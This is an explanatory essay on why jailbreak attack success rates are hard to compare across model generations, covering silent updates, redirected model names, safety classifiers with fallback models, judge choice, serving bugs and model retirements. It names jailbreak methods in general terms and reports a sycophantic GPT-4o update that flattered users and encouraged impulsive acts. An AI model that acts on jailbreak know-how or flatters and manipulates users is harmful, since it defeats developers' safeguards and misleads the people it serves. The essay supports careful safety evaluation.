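# Silent model updates and retired models as obstacles to comparing jailbreak resistance over time

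## What a comparison of jailbreak resistance over time has to hold fixed

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as a request for help building a phishing website. Known jailbreaks include role-play scenarios, requests translated into rarely spoken languages, and strings of odd characters that a search program finds by trial and error. Developers try to make each new model harder to jailbreak than the one before. Checking whether they succeed requires testing an old model and a new one with the same attacks. This is difficult because the old model has often changed since its release or is no longer available.

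### What a researcher actually tests

Most commercial models run only on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Researchers use these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text and a model name over the internet and receive a reply. Some model names include a date, and a version offered under a dated name is called a snapshot. For example, gpt-4-0613 is OpenAI's June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. An undated name such as gpt-3.5-turbo is an alias, which the developer can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI switched gpt-3.5-turbo from snapshot 0613 to snapshot 0125 on 16 February 2024, as Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) report in *Robustness Over Time*.

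A snapshot is only part of what produces the reply. The served system also includes hidden instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text, filters that screen requests and replies, routing software that picks a model for each request, and inference software that runs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The reply also depends on settings, above all temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the reply as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt, L is the target system and φ is its configuration, which includes hidden instructions, temperature and maximum length. Changing φ can change the score even if the weights stay the same.

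Jailbreak resistance is usually scored by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests that get a real answer under an attack. The baseline answer rate is the share of the same requests answered with no attack. For both rates, a judge (a person, rule or model) decides whether a reply counts as a real answer.

The baseline, the rate of unsafe replies to plain requests, can considerably change how a jailbreak result is read. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous requests to eight models, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points, less than half of the final rate. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. One explanation Maple and colleagues offer is that these models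 refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. If so, a low ASR on well-known attacks may reflect recognition of the attacks' style, and attacks in a new style could succeed more often.

### Attacks by year against models by year

Put attacks in rows by the year they appeared and models in columns by the year of their release. Each cell then holds one ASR. The row of old attacks is easy to fill, since the prompts sit in public collections and anyone with an account can send them to a new model. The row of new attacks needs an old model that still answers, and developers have shut many of those down. Researchers have filled parts of such a grid while the snapshots were available, among them Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*

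Here is a grid with invented figures.

| | 2023 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| **2023 attacks** | 70% | 5% |
| **2026 attacks** | missing | 40% |

Suppose the missing cell, the success rate of current attacks on the old model, is 95%. Those attacks succeed 40% of the time on the 2026 model, so it is much harder to jailbreak than the old one. The 2026 model still fails so often because attacks have also improved, from 70% to 95% success on the old model.

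Suppose the missing cell is 45%. The two models are then five points apart against current attacks. If we treat the cells as separate samples of 100 requests each, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points in either direction, so five points would not be evidence of a difference. The fall from 70% to 5% would still be real, but it would show improvement only against the attacks of 2023, which the developer had three years to collect and train against. If the missing cell were below 40%, the newer model would be the weaker one against current attacks.

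The published record often holds only the two figures on the diagonal: 70% then, 40% now. Write x for the missing cell, and the 30-point fall splits into two parts:

70 − 40 = (70 − x) + (x − 40)

The first bracket is the effect of changing the attacks while keeping the old model. The second is the effect of changing the model while keeping the new attacks, and a claim of better resistance has to rest on this second effect. If x is 95, the brackets are −25 and 55. If x is 45, they are 25 and 5. Both pairs add up to 30, so the two published figures are not enough to tell these cases apart.

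### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The missing cell could plausibly be 45%, which would mean that newer attacks work worse on the 2023 model than older ones did. People develop attacks against particular models, and those attacks do not always work as well on others.

A fixed attack reuses the same set of prompts, unchanged, on every model. An adaptive attack starts afresh against each model, typically with a program that reads each refusal and revises the prompt. Fixed attacks are appealing for comparisons over time because every model gets the same prompts, but those prompts may not be equally strong against every model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a carry-over rate of only about 0.61 between models that share a training recipe. Of 3,212 prompts, 151 worked at least nine times in ten on every model. If models trained the same way differ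 this much, a prompt set tuned on a 2023 model is a doubtful test of a 2026 one.

In *JailMeter*, one of the few studies to test a grid of attacks and models, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks, ordered by publication date, on 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. ASR fell overall for newer models, and they take this as a sign of better safety training. But they generated the attack prompts on just two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, and reused them on the rest. Some of the decline may therefore come from differences between the newer models and the two used to generate the prompts, and we can't tell from the grid how much.

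Huang and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs because they could not follow a complicated multi-step jailbreak and gave off-topic answers. The 2023 model could fail in the same way on a 2026 attack. The missing cell might then come out at 45% because the model was too weak to carry out the instructions, and a reader would mistake this for resistance. So even with a full grid, someone has to examine how the attacks failed.

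Adaptive attacks avoid the problem of fit, and they can reverse the conclusion drawn from fixed prompts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of fixed prompt transformations had almost no success against either model. Attacks that searched and revised did better. On the two attack families run against both of these models and the newer Fable 5.1 (a tree search and a single persuasive message), the ASR was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

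An adaptive attack produces different prompts for each model, so a comparison has to hold the procedure fixed: which model writes the revisions, how many rounds it gets, and when it stops. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much an attack's budget can affect its score. On the open-weight model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% and a fictional-scenario attack called DeepInception scored 32%. When they cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave DeepInception five replies per request instead of one, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%.

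### Why "70% then, 40% now" mixes several changes

A comparison that isolates the effect of the model must hold everything else fixed: the requests, the attack and its budget, the number of tries and the rule for counting them, the sampling settings, and the judge. Two papers published three years apart may differ in all of these.

Changing only the judge can move an attack success rate (ASR) from near 100% to near zero. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks in low-resource languages on three open-weight models. The ASR was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. Much of the gap came from replies that merely translated the request back into English, which made up 31 of 50 replies from one of the models.

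Huang and colleagues compared existing judges on 330 replies, after removing the open refusals. Their precision and recall figures imply that human annotators accepted 73 of the replies as real answers, while one published judge accepted 305 and another accepted none. The ASR for the same replies is therefore 22%, 92% or zero, depending on who judges them. They also found that one well-known scoring method no longer detected any successes correctly when they ran it on GPT-5.1, a stronger model than they had tried before. If a research group upgrades its judge between 2023 and 2026, it has changed how it measures success, and its earlier and later scores may not be comparable. A judge that runs behind an API can also be updated or shut down, like the models under test.

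Using one judge throughout does not fully settle the matter. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic for a single try per request. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge detects, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is then

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, against 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge errs equally often on both, but the different mix of false positives and false negatives produces a 14-point difference in ASR. Comparisons across model generations run this risk because the style of replies changes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which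 judges often mistook a particular safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023.

The number of tries per request also has to be held fixed. ASR is normally the share of requests for which at least one reply counts as a success. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, this is 1% after one try and about 60% after 90. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation, with a different judge, had reported 31% for a single try. A single try is not a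 reliable standard either, because nearly one prompt in five in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) received both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten replies. The Fable 5 study divides by attempts rather than requests, so its 8.19% is not comparable with per-request figures from other studies.

The choice of questions also affects the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier benchmark had classified as political activity forbidden by OpenAI's rules. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that answers the two allowed requests is behaving as its developer intended, so an ASR over such a set partly measures how the benchmark's makers interpreted the rules.

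Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the attack success rates reported in the papers that introduced their attacks. They attribute this to the models, the settings and, above all, the lack of an agreed definition of success. The average gap between plain and attacked requests fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of their benchmark to 7.57 in version 1.0, but they do not treat this as evidence that models became safer, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators all differ between the two versions.

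Whether to hold hidden instructions and filters fixed depends on the claim being tested. Researchers asking whether safety training has improved need to compare weights, with the filters off or identical, while those asking whether the product has become safer should keep each year's filters, since they are part of the product. Either comparison is reasonable if the researchers know which one their data support, but with a closed model they often don't know.

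### Three different obstacles

When an alias switches to a newer snapshot, accurate test results end up attributed to the wrong model. A researcher who tested gpt-3.5-turbo in January 2024 and again in March tested two snapshots under one name. Because OpenAI published the switch, a later reader can work out which snapshot each test used, as long as the tests are dated.

An unrecorded safety patch is worse. A safety patch is a change a developer makes to stop a known jailbreak or class of jailbreaks. It doesn't have to change the weights, and can be a new filter in front of an old snapshot. The patch is a silent update if users aren't told about it and the model's name stays the same. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI emails users about model updates but that some updates come without notice. In the invented grid, suppose a researcher reruns the 2023 attacks in 2026 on the 2023 model and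 gets 20% instead of the original 70%. The cell now describes a 2023 model with later defences around it, and the newer model's advantage looks much smaller than it was. The grid doesn't show the error, because every cell still has a number in it.

A shutdown, unlike a silent update, is at least visible. Deprecation is a developer's notice that it will withdraw a model, and shutdown is the date after which the model is no longer available. Hosting companies can also withdraw models at short notice. Maple and colleagues picked ten open-weight models and lost access to two before finishing their evaluation, when the host, Together AI, changed its offering. Researchers can in principle run open-weight models on other machines. Once a closed model is shut down, outside researchers have only saved replies and scores, so they cannot test it against attacks developed later.

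## Developers' records of changes behind an unchanged model name

Developers record many of the changes they make behind a model name. OpenAI and Google keep dated lists of changes to their APIs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of updates and faults that users complained about. Researchers can often use these records to work out which model version a name referred to on a given day. The records usually include a dated entry when an alias moves to a different version, but they may not mention that a filter has become stricter.

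### Aliases that move

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes the alias chat-latest as a pointer to the latest model in ChatGPT, warns that the snapshot behind it will change regularly, and recommends using other models in production. OpenAI released the alias on 5 May 2026 and recorded updates on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. It also changed which ChatGPT model the alias follows, from the "Instant" model in May to the latest model available to paying Plus and Pro subscribers by August.

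Developers can change the model behind an alias even when the alias includes a version number. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026 and re-pointed it on 16 March. Aliases without the word "latest" can change too. Google (2026) records in its Gemini API release notes that it moved both gemini-1.5-flash-latest and gemini-1.5-flash to snapshot 002 in late 2024.

The harm from a change behind an unchanged model name depends on what the developer records. When OpenAI pointed several audio aliases to new snapshots in January 2026, it named the new snapshots and gave the dated names of the old ones so that users could go back. Its changelog entries for chat-latest give no dated names, so someone who measured an attack success rate on chat-latest in June cannot look up that snapshot's name there and request it again.

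Google names the models behind its "latest" aliases, but it can also redirect requests for those models. It pointed gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview in January 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash in May. A researcher who tested the alias in June can therefore look up which model answered. But since 8 October, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, so the researcher can no longer repeat the test by requesting the original model by name.

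Comparing or pooling attack success rates from before and after such a switch can mislead in either direction, because the newer snapshot may be easier or harder to jailbreak.

### Dated and stable names that redirect

Even a model name with a date in it, which most researchers would expect to stay fixed, can be redirected to a newer version. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a second preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and announced that the older name would automatically point to the new version. From 26 June both names redirected to gemini-2.5-pro, the stable release. Requests to the 03-25 name could thus reach three versions of the model in under three months.

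The first redirect was visible in the API's replies. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer pasted a reply to a request for the 03-25 model, and the reply's version field listed 05-06. Many programs that call an API keep only the text of the reply, and a study that did so would have lost the only evidence that the model had changed.

The same name may also have led to different models on different platforms. In a later post in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer described testing the two dated names through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with a fixed random seed and temperature zero. The developer compared the text, the token counts and the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). The two names gave completely different results, which suggests that Vertex AI still served the original March model. One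 forum user's test is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to record the platform along with the model name.

That developer also pointed to a public benchmark of recall over long texts. The two dated previews scored almost the same on it, while an experimental version of the March model, which Google had not redirected, kept its earlier, much higher score. If the developer's reading is right, both previews' scores came from the May model.

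Jailbreak comparisons can go wrong in the same way. On 8 October 2026, Google withdrew gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released as generally available eight weeks earlier, and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. A researcher who now runs the same attacks under both model names sends every request to version 3.8. The two attack success rates will differ only by chance, and the researcher may conclude that the newer release brought no improvement. Such redirects bias the measured difference towards zero, and a larger sample makes the false result look more certain.

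Users in the forum thread disagreed about whether Google had done anything wrong. Some argued that a preview is experimental by definition and that nobody should expect it to stay the same. Others answered that a date in a name serves no purpose unless it identifies a version. One developer would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an error message is easier to diagnose than an application that behaves differently for no visible reason.

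### Hidden instructions and default settings

In April 2025 OpenAI changed both the weights and the system prompt (the hidden instructions) of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a week, without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence. OpenAI began rolling out a retrained version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

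A tester who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could have been testing the old version, the new one, the new one with edited instructions, or the old one again after it was restored. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had too little information. A more sycophantic model might also be easier to jailbreak through persistent requests, though OpenAI published no jailbreak results for the update.

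Testers can also get different systems under the same model name on the same day. OpenAI tries out candidate models on a small number of ChatGPT users before launch, and Anthropic first deploys changes to small groups. Two research teams may therefore get different results because the developer placed them in different groups.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a similar set of changes to the company's coding tool. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

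None of this affected the API, so the same model could behave differently in Claude Code and through the API on the same day, and a jailbreak result from one may not apply to the other. Anthropic told users about the effort change in the product, but it discovered only later, through a broader set of tests, that the length instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

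A length limit could lower an ASR without making the model refuse more often. Many judges count a reply as a success only if it is specific and detailed, and a short reply has less room for detail. The effect of lower reasoning effort is harder to predict. A model that thinks for less time might miss a disguised request, which would raise the ASR, or fail to carry out a complicated one, which would lower it.

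### Filters, and fallback to another model

Anthropic sells access to one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Fable 5 includes safety classifiers, which are programs that can decline a request, and that Mythos 5 does not.

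Someone with access to both models could run the same attacks on each and attribute most of the difference in results to the classifiers. Few outsiders can do this, because Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to participants in its Project Glasswing programme.

When a Fable classifier blocks a request, another model may answer it. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's help pages now list Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and life-science requests and Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques, for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. So the model that answers a blocked biology request to Fable 5 has changed since launch under the same Fable 5 name.

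This switching is on by default in Claude's own apps. *Behold Mythos!* reports that users see a message when the less powerful model is responding. Through the API, developers have to plan for refusals and can choose to retry on another Claude model. Someone who keeps the messages from the apps can therefore see when the model switched, but a change in how readily the classifier blocks requests is much harder to see.

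The effect on an ASR is simple to write down. Let c be the share of attacked requests that the classifier blocks, a the success rate on requests that get through, and b the fallback model's success rate on the blocked ones. Then

ASR with fallback = (1 − c) × a + c × b

If a block counts as a failure and no other model answers, the second term disappears. In an invented case with c = 80%, a = 20% and b = 10%, the ASR is 4% without fallback and 12% with it. Two thirds of the successes in the second figure come from the fallback model, so listing them under "Fable 5" credits them to the wrong system.

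If the developer then loosens the classifier so that it blocks 40% of the requests, and a and b stay the same, the ASR rises to 12% without fallback and 16% with it. No weights have changed, but a reader who knew only the model's name would think that the model had become easier to jailbreak or that attackers had improved.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure describes ordinary use and can't be used to estimate c in a jailbreak test, where the developer wants the model to refuse every request. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and web search results, so in a test run from an account with a long history, content other than the attack prompt could trigger a block.

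Some evaluators include a model's configuration in its label. *Behold Mythos!* describes a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, that listed Fable 5 at maximum effort "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". Jailbreak studies would benefit from doing the same, and from reporting blocked requests, fallback answers and the main model's refusals separately.

OpenAI has also added safeguards around its models. While GPT-6 Astra works on multi-step agent tasks, OpenAI runs what it calls misalignment monitoring, which can stop a conversation for review. An attack that takes many steps might therefore succeed on one run and end early on another, depending on when the monitoring intervenes.

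### Changes and faults in inference software

Developers also change the software that runs the weights, usually to make it faster. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had optimised this software to run GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster, and that the model and its weights were unchanged. Such a change need not affect jailbreak resistance, but it can introduce small numerical differences that alter which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the reply depends on that word.

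OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded the models' understanding of images. It advised users who work with images to rerun their evaluations. A model that cannot read an image properly may miss a harmful request inside it, so a test of image-based jailbreaks before the fix could have made the models look more resistant than they were.

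Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of inference faults. It covers three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

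The fallback formula also gives the size of this effect if c is the share of misrouted requests. If the wrong servers had raised or lowered the success rate by 10 points, the average over all traffic would have moved by 1.6 points in the worst hour. When only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, it would have moved by less than a tenth of a point, which is too small to notice with a single try per request.

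The fault is more serious for jailbreak testing. Many attacks take several turns, and Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Other attacks try the same request many times and need only one success. If each try had an independent 0.8% chance of misrouting, a request tried 90 times would have had a 51% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

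The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own API, but not on other companies' platforms. Corrupted replies are less useful, so a strict judge might reject some answers it would otherwise have counted as successes.

The third bug affected how the software picked the next token. Anthropic's models compute probabilities for all possible tokens and then sample from the most likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Under some conditions, this method returned completely wrong results and could even drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on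 one request and fail on the next.

In December 2024 Anthropic found an earlier version of the problem, in which its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. This matters especially to researchers because many studies choose that setting, which should make replies repeatable. When a model is about to refuse, the most probable next token usually begins the refusal, so losing it could change the refusal into something else. Anthropic gave no figures for refusals, so it is unknown whether this happened often enough to affect an ASR.

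Anthropic's own tests missed these faults for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside team with a few hundred prompts would have had little chance of spotting them.

### What a dated name fixes, and what a reply reveals

In these records, developers claim to have frozen less than a dated model name suggests. When OpenAI announced its faster inference software, it gave an assurance about the weights, which could not cover the whole served system because the inference software had changed.

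Anthropic stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that it aims for the same quality on every hardware platform. Replies can still differ without breaking these commitments. After fixing the third bug, Anthropic warned that the corrected software might slightly change which tokens the model considers. Fable 5's API name, claude-fable-5, has no date, and Anthropic describes its work on the blocking safeguards as continuous, so users should expect the classifiers behind that name to change.

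Google's statements gave researchers the least to rely on. The developer who opened the forum thread accepted that Google's documentation allowed it to change or remove preview models without notice, but complained that the documentation didn't address names with dates. The redirect of the 03-25 preview showed that a date in the name did not guarantee even the same weights. General availability does not guarantee this either, as the routing of gemini-3.7-flash in October 2026 shows.

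API replies can fill some of the gaps in developers' records. Google's version field exposed the 03-25 redirect. OpenAI designed a broader signal for its Chat Completions API, the system_fingerprint field, which holds a code for the backend configuration that produced the reply. OpenAI meant developers to use it with a seed setting that makes sampling mostly repeatable. A new code indicates that something on the server has changed but doesn't identify what. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a filter outside that configuration could have. Researchers who plan to use the field should first check that replies from their chosen model and API contain it.

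In June 2026, OpenAI released a dashboard that shows customers blocked requests, grouped by an identifier that the customer attaches to each end user. For testers who attach identifiers, the dashboard can help separate blocks from the model's own refusals.

Other tools for checking a model are disappearing. The developer who tested Vertex AI relied on temperature zero and token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra supports neither custom temperatures nor token probabilities, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026.

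### Why developers change safeguards quickly and publish little

Developers change the parts around the weights mainly because it is faster. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could edit the system prompt in one night, while restoring the old version took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Similarly, a developer that learns of a new jailbreak can adjust a filter or an instruction long before it can retrain and test a model.

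Developers also expect to correct safeguards after launch. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers strict so that it could release the model safely and quickly. It accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests and promised to reduce those errors as fast as it could. If classifiers are strictest at launch, a model's ASR may be lowest in its first weeks and rise later, even though its weights haven't changed.

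Google's reason for revising its previews had more to do with the models than with safeguards. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API said the company releases previews to get early feedback and revises them until it has a good candidate for general release.

Developers' reasons for saying little are more varied. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it did not announce it, but it later promised to announce even subtle updates. Anthropic said that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, and that it did so this time because the faults were so complex. A precise description of a new filter would also help people get past it, though neither company gave this reason in these accounts. For part of August 2025, Anthropic could not have disclosed its faults because it had not yet found them.

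The table lists each mechanism with one documented case. The last column gives possible effects because none of these developers published ASRs from before and after the change.

| Mechanism | Documented case | Does the name change? | Does the reply reveal it? | Possible effect on a measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-pointed alias | chat-latest, May to October 2026 | No | Only if a version field names the snapshot | Up or down; two models appear as one |
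| Redirected dated or stable name | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, May 2025 | No | Yes, in the version field | Old and new models look alike |
| Changed hidden instruction | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | No | No | Up or down; length limits may lower it |
| Changed filter | Fable 5 classifiers, which Anthropic revises continuously | No | A block may be visible, a new threshold is not | Down if stricter, up if looser |
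| Fallback to another model | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, 2026 | No | Yes, through a notice in the apps | Includes the second model's successes |
| Change or fault in inference software | Claude serving faults, August and September 2025 | No | Rarely, as when stray characters appear | Usually small; larger with many tries or turns |

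## Retirement schedules and which old models can still be tested

### The Codex shutdown

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its code-writing model, that it would end access three days later. Codex was based on GPT-3, and OpenAI had offered it as a free, limited beta since 2021. Many researchers had used it. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 96 computer science preprints that named Codex in their abstracts, and they thought the total number of papers using it was higher.

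Some have argued that small changes in a model can have large effects on a result, so checking the result requires the exact model that produced it. If a second team gets a different result with a newer model, it cannot tell whether the change of model caused the difference or the original paper was wrong. Jailbreak studies have the same problem. When an attack that reportedly worked on a retired model fails on its replacement, the replacement may be more resistant, or the original study may have counted too many replies as successes.

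After criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that researchers would keep access to Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan thought the terms were poor because applicants had to fill in a form, OpenAI decided who qualified as a researcher, and access lasted for a limited period of unknown length. OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had always been a free beta with heavy limits on use, unlike OpenAI's widely available models. That is a reasonable answer to a business that built a product on a beta, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to check the published results.

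Some users kept Codex for longer than three days. OpenAI later listed one Codex model, code-davinci-002, for a second shutdown on 4 January 2024, which suggests that approved researchers had it for about nine more months. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, retired its copy on 14 June 2024.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that OpenAI maintained dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months, but in practice OpenAI kept them much longer. The first GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, was available for three years.

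### From notice to shutdown

OpenAI now has a written retirement policy, set out in its *Deprecations*. Before retiring a model, it emails the customers using it, publishes a shutdown date and keeps the model running until then. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

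Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The dates in its *Model deprecations* show that users of Claude 2 and 2.1 had 181 days and users of Claude Opus 3 had 189, but all six notices since December 2025 have given 60 to 62 days. That leaves little time for a jailbreak study if the team still has to get funding and ethical approval and develop attacks.

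Google promises advance notice, but *Gemini deprecations* sets no minimum number of days and lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates. Google Cloud used to release most stable models with a retirement date, but by May 2026 it had switched to announcing the date once the next stable version is out. It also postponed some retirements. In March 2026 it planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, but by May it had moved the date to 16 October at the earliest.

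Providers can shut down preview models before studies of them are published. Google released gemini-3-pro-preview on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, less than four months later.

Providers often close a model to new users before they retire it. OpenAI closed gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 to new users in June 2024, three months before it shut the model down. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before retirement. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months. It applies this rule by subscription, so a new subscription within the same organisation does not inherit access. During a model's last six months on Azure, the team that published a jailbreak result may therefore be able to repeat it, while a team without existing access cannot check it.

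### Cloud hosts with other dates

A model may remain available on another company's platform after its developer retires it, or it may be retired there first. Microsoft retired gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on Azure on 13 February 2025, five months after OpenAI did, but retired gpt-4-0613 on 6 June 2025, 16 months before OpenAI. Retirement dates for Anthropic's models also vary, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists a shutdown date of 23 August for existing customers.

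Hosts also change their retirement dates. In June 2023, Microsoft expected gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to expire no earlier than 15 October of that year, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023). By July 2024 Microsoft had moved the earliest date to 1 October 2024, and two months later it moved the date to 27 January 2025. Microsoft retired the model in February 2025. Its current policy is not to extend retirement dates at a customer's request.

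Automatic upgrades are a greater risk to a comparison than early retirement. On Azure, customers create a deployment, a named connection to a model version. They can let Microsoft upgrade it whenever a new default version appears, only when the current version expires, or never. Microsoft says that a deployment with upgrades forbidden returns errors after its model version is retired. This is the safest setting for research, since only a testing program that handles errors badly would record one as a refusal.

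From 13 November 2024, Microsoft upgraded versions 0301, 0613 and 1106 of GPT-3.5, which jailbreak researchers use, to version 0125 in deployments set to follow the default, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. A researcher who had set up one deployment for each of the four versions and left that setting on would have measured version 0125 four times after the upgrade.

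The second upgrade moved deployments to a different model family. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o and upgraded standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. OpenAI was still serving both GPT-4o snapshots through its own API. Microsoft carries out such upgrades region by region, so for a while two teams with the same settings in different regions could have reached different models.

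### Which models from jailbreak studies still answer

The table covers models that jailbreak researchers have tested often, including the March and June 2023 GPT-4 snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared, and some later models. It is current as of the start of December 2026. The second column gives the date in the model's name if there is one, which can be a few days or weeks before public release. For the first three Claude models, the column gives the month of release, and for the Google models, it gives the release date in Google Cloud's records. The shutdown dates are for the developer's own service.

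| Model | Date in name, or release | Shutdown | Months available | Can an outsider still query it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 18 | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 | 15 | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 6 November 2023 | 28 September 2026 | 35 | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 25 January 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 33 | No |
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 | No |
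| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 | No |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 29 | No |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | 26 March 2026 | 26 | No |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 | No |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | Yes, until shutdown |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 26 | Yes, until shutdown |
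| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | Yes, until shutdown |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 | Yes, until shutdown |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | Yes, until shutdown |
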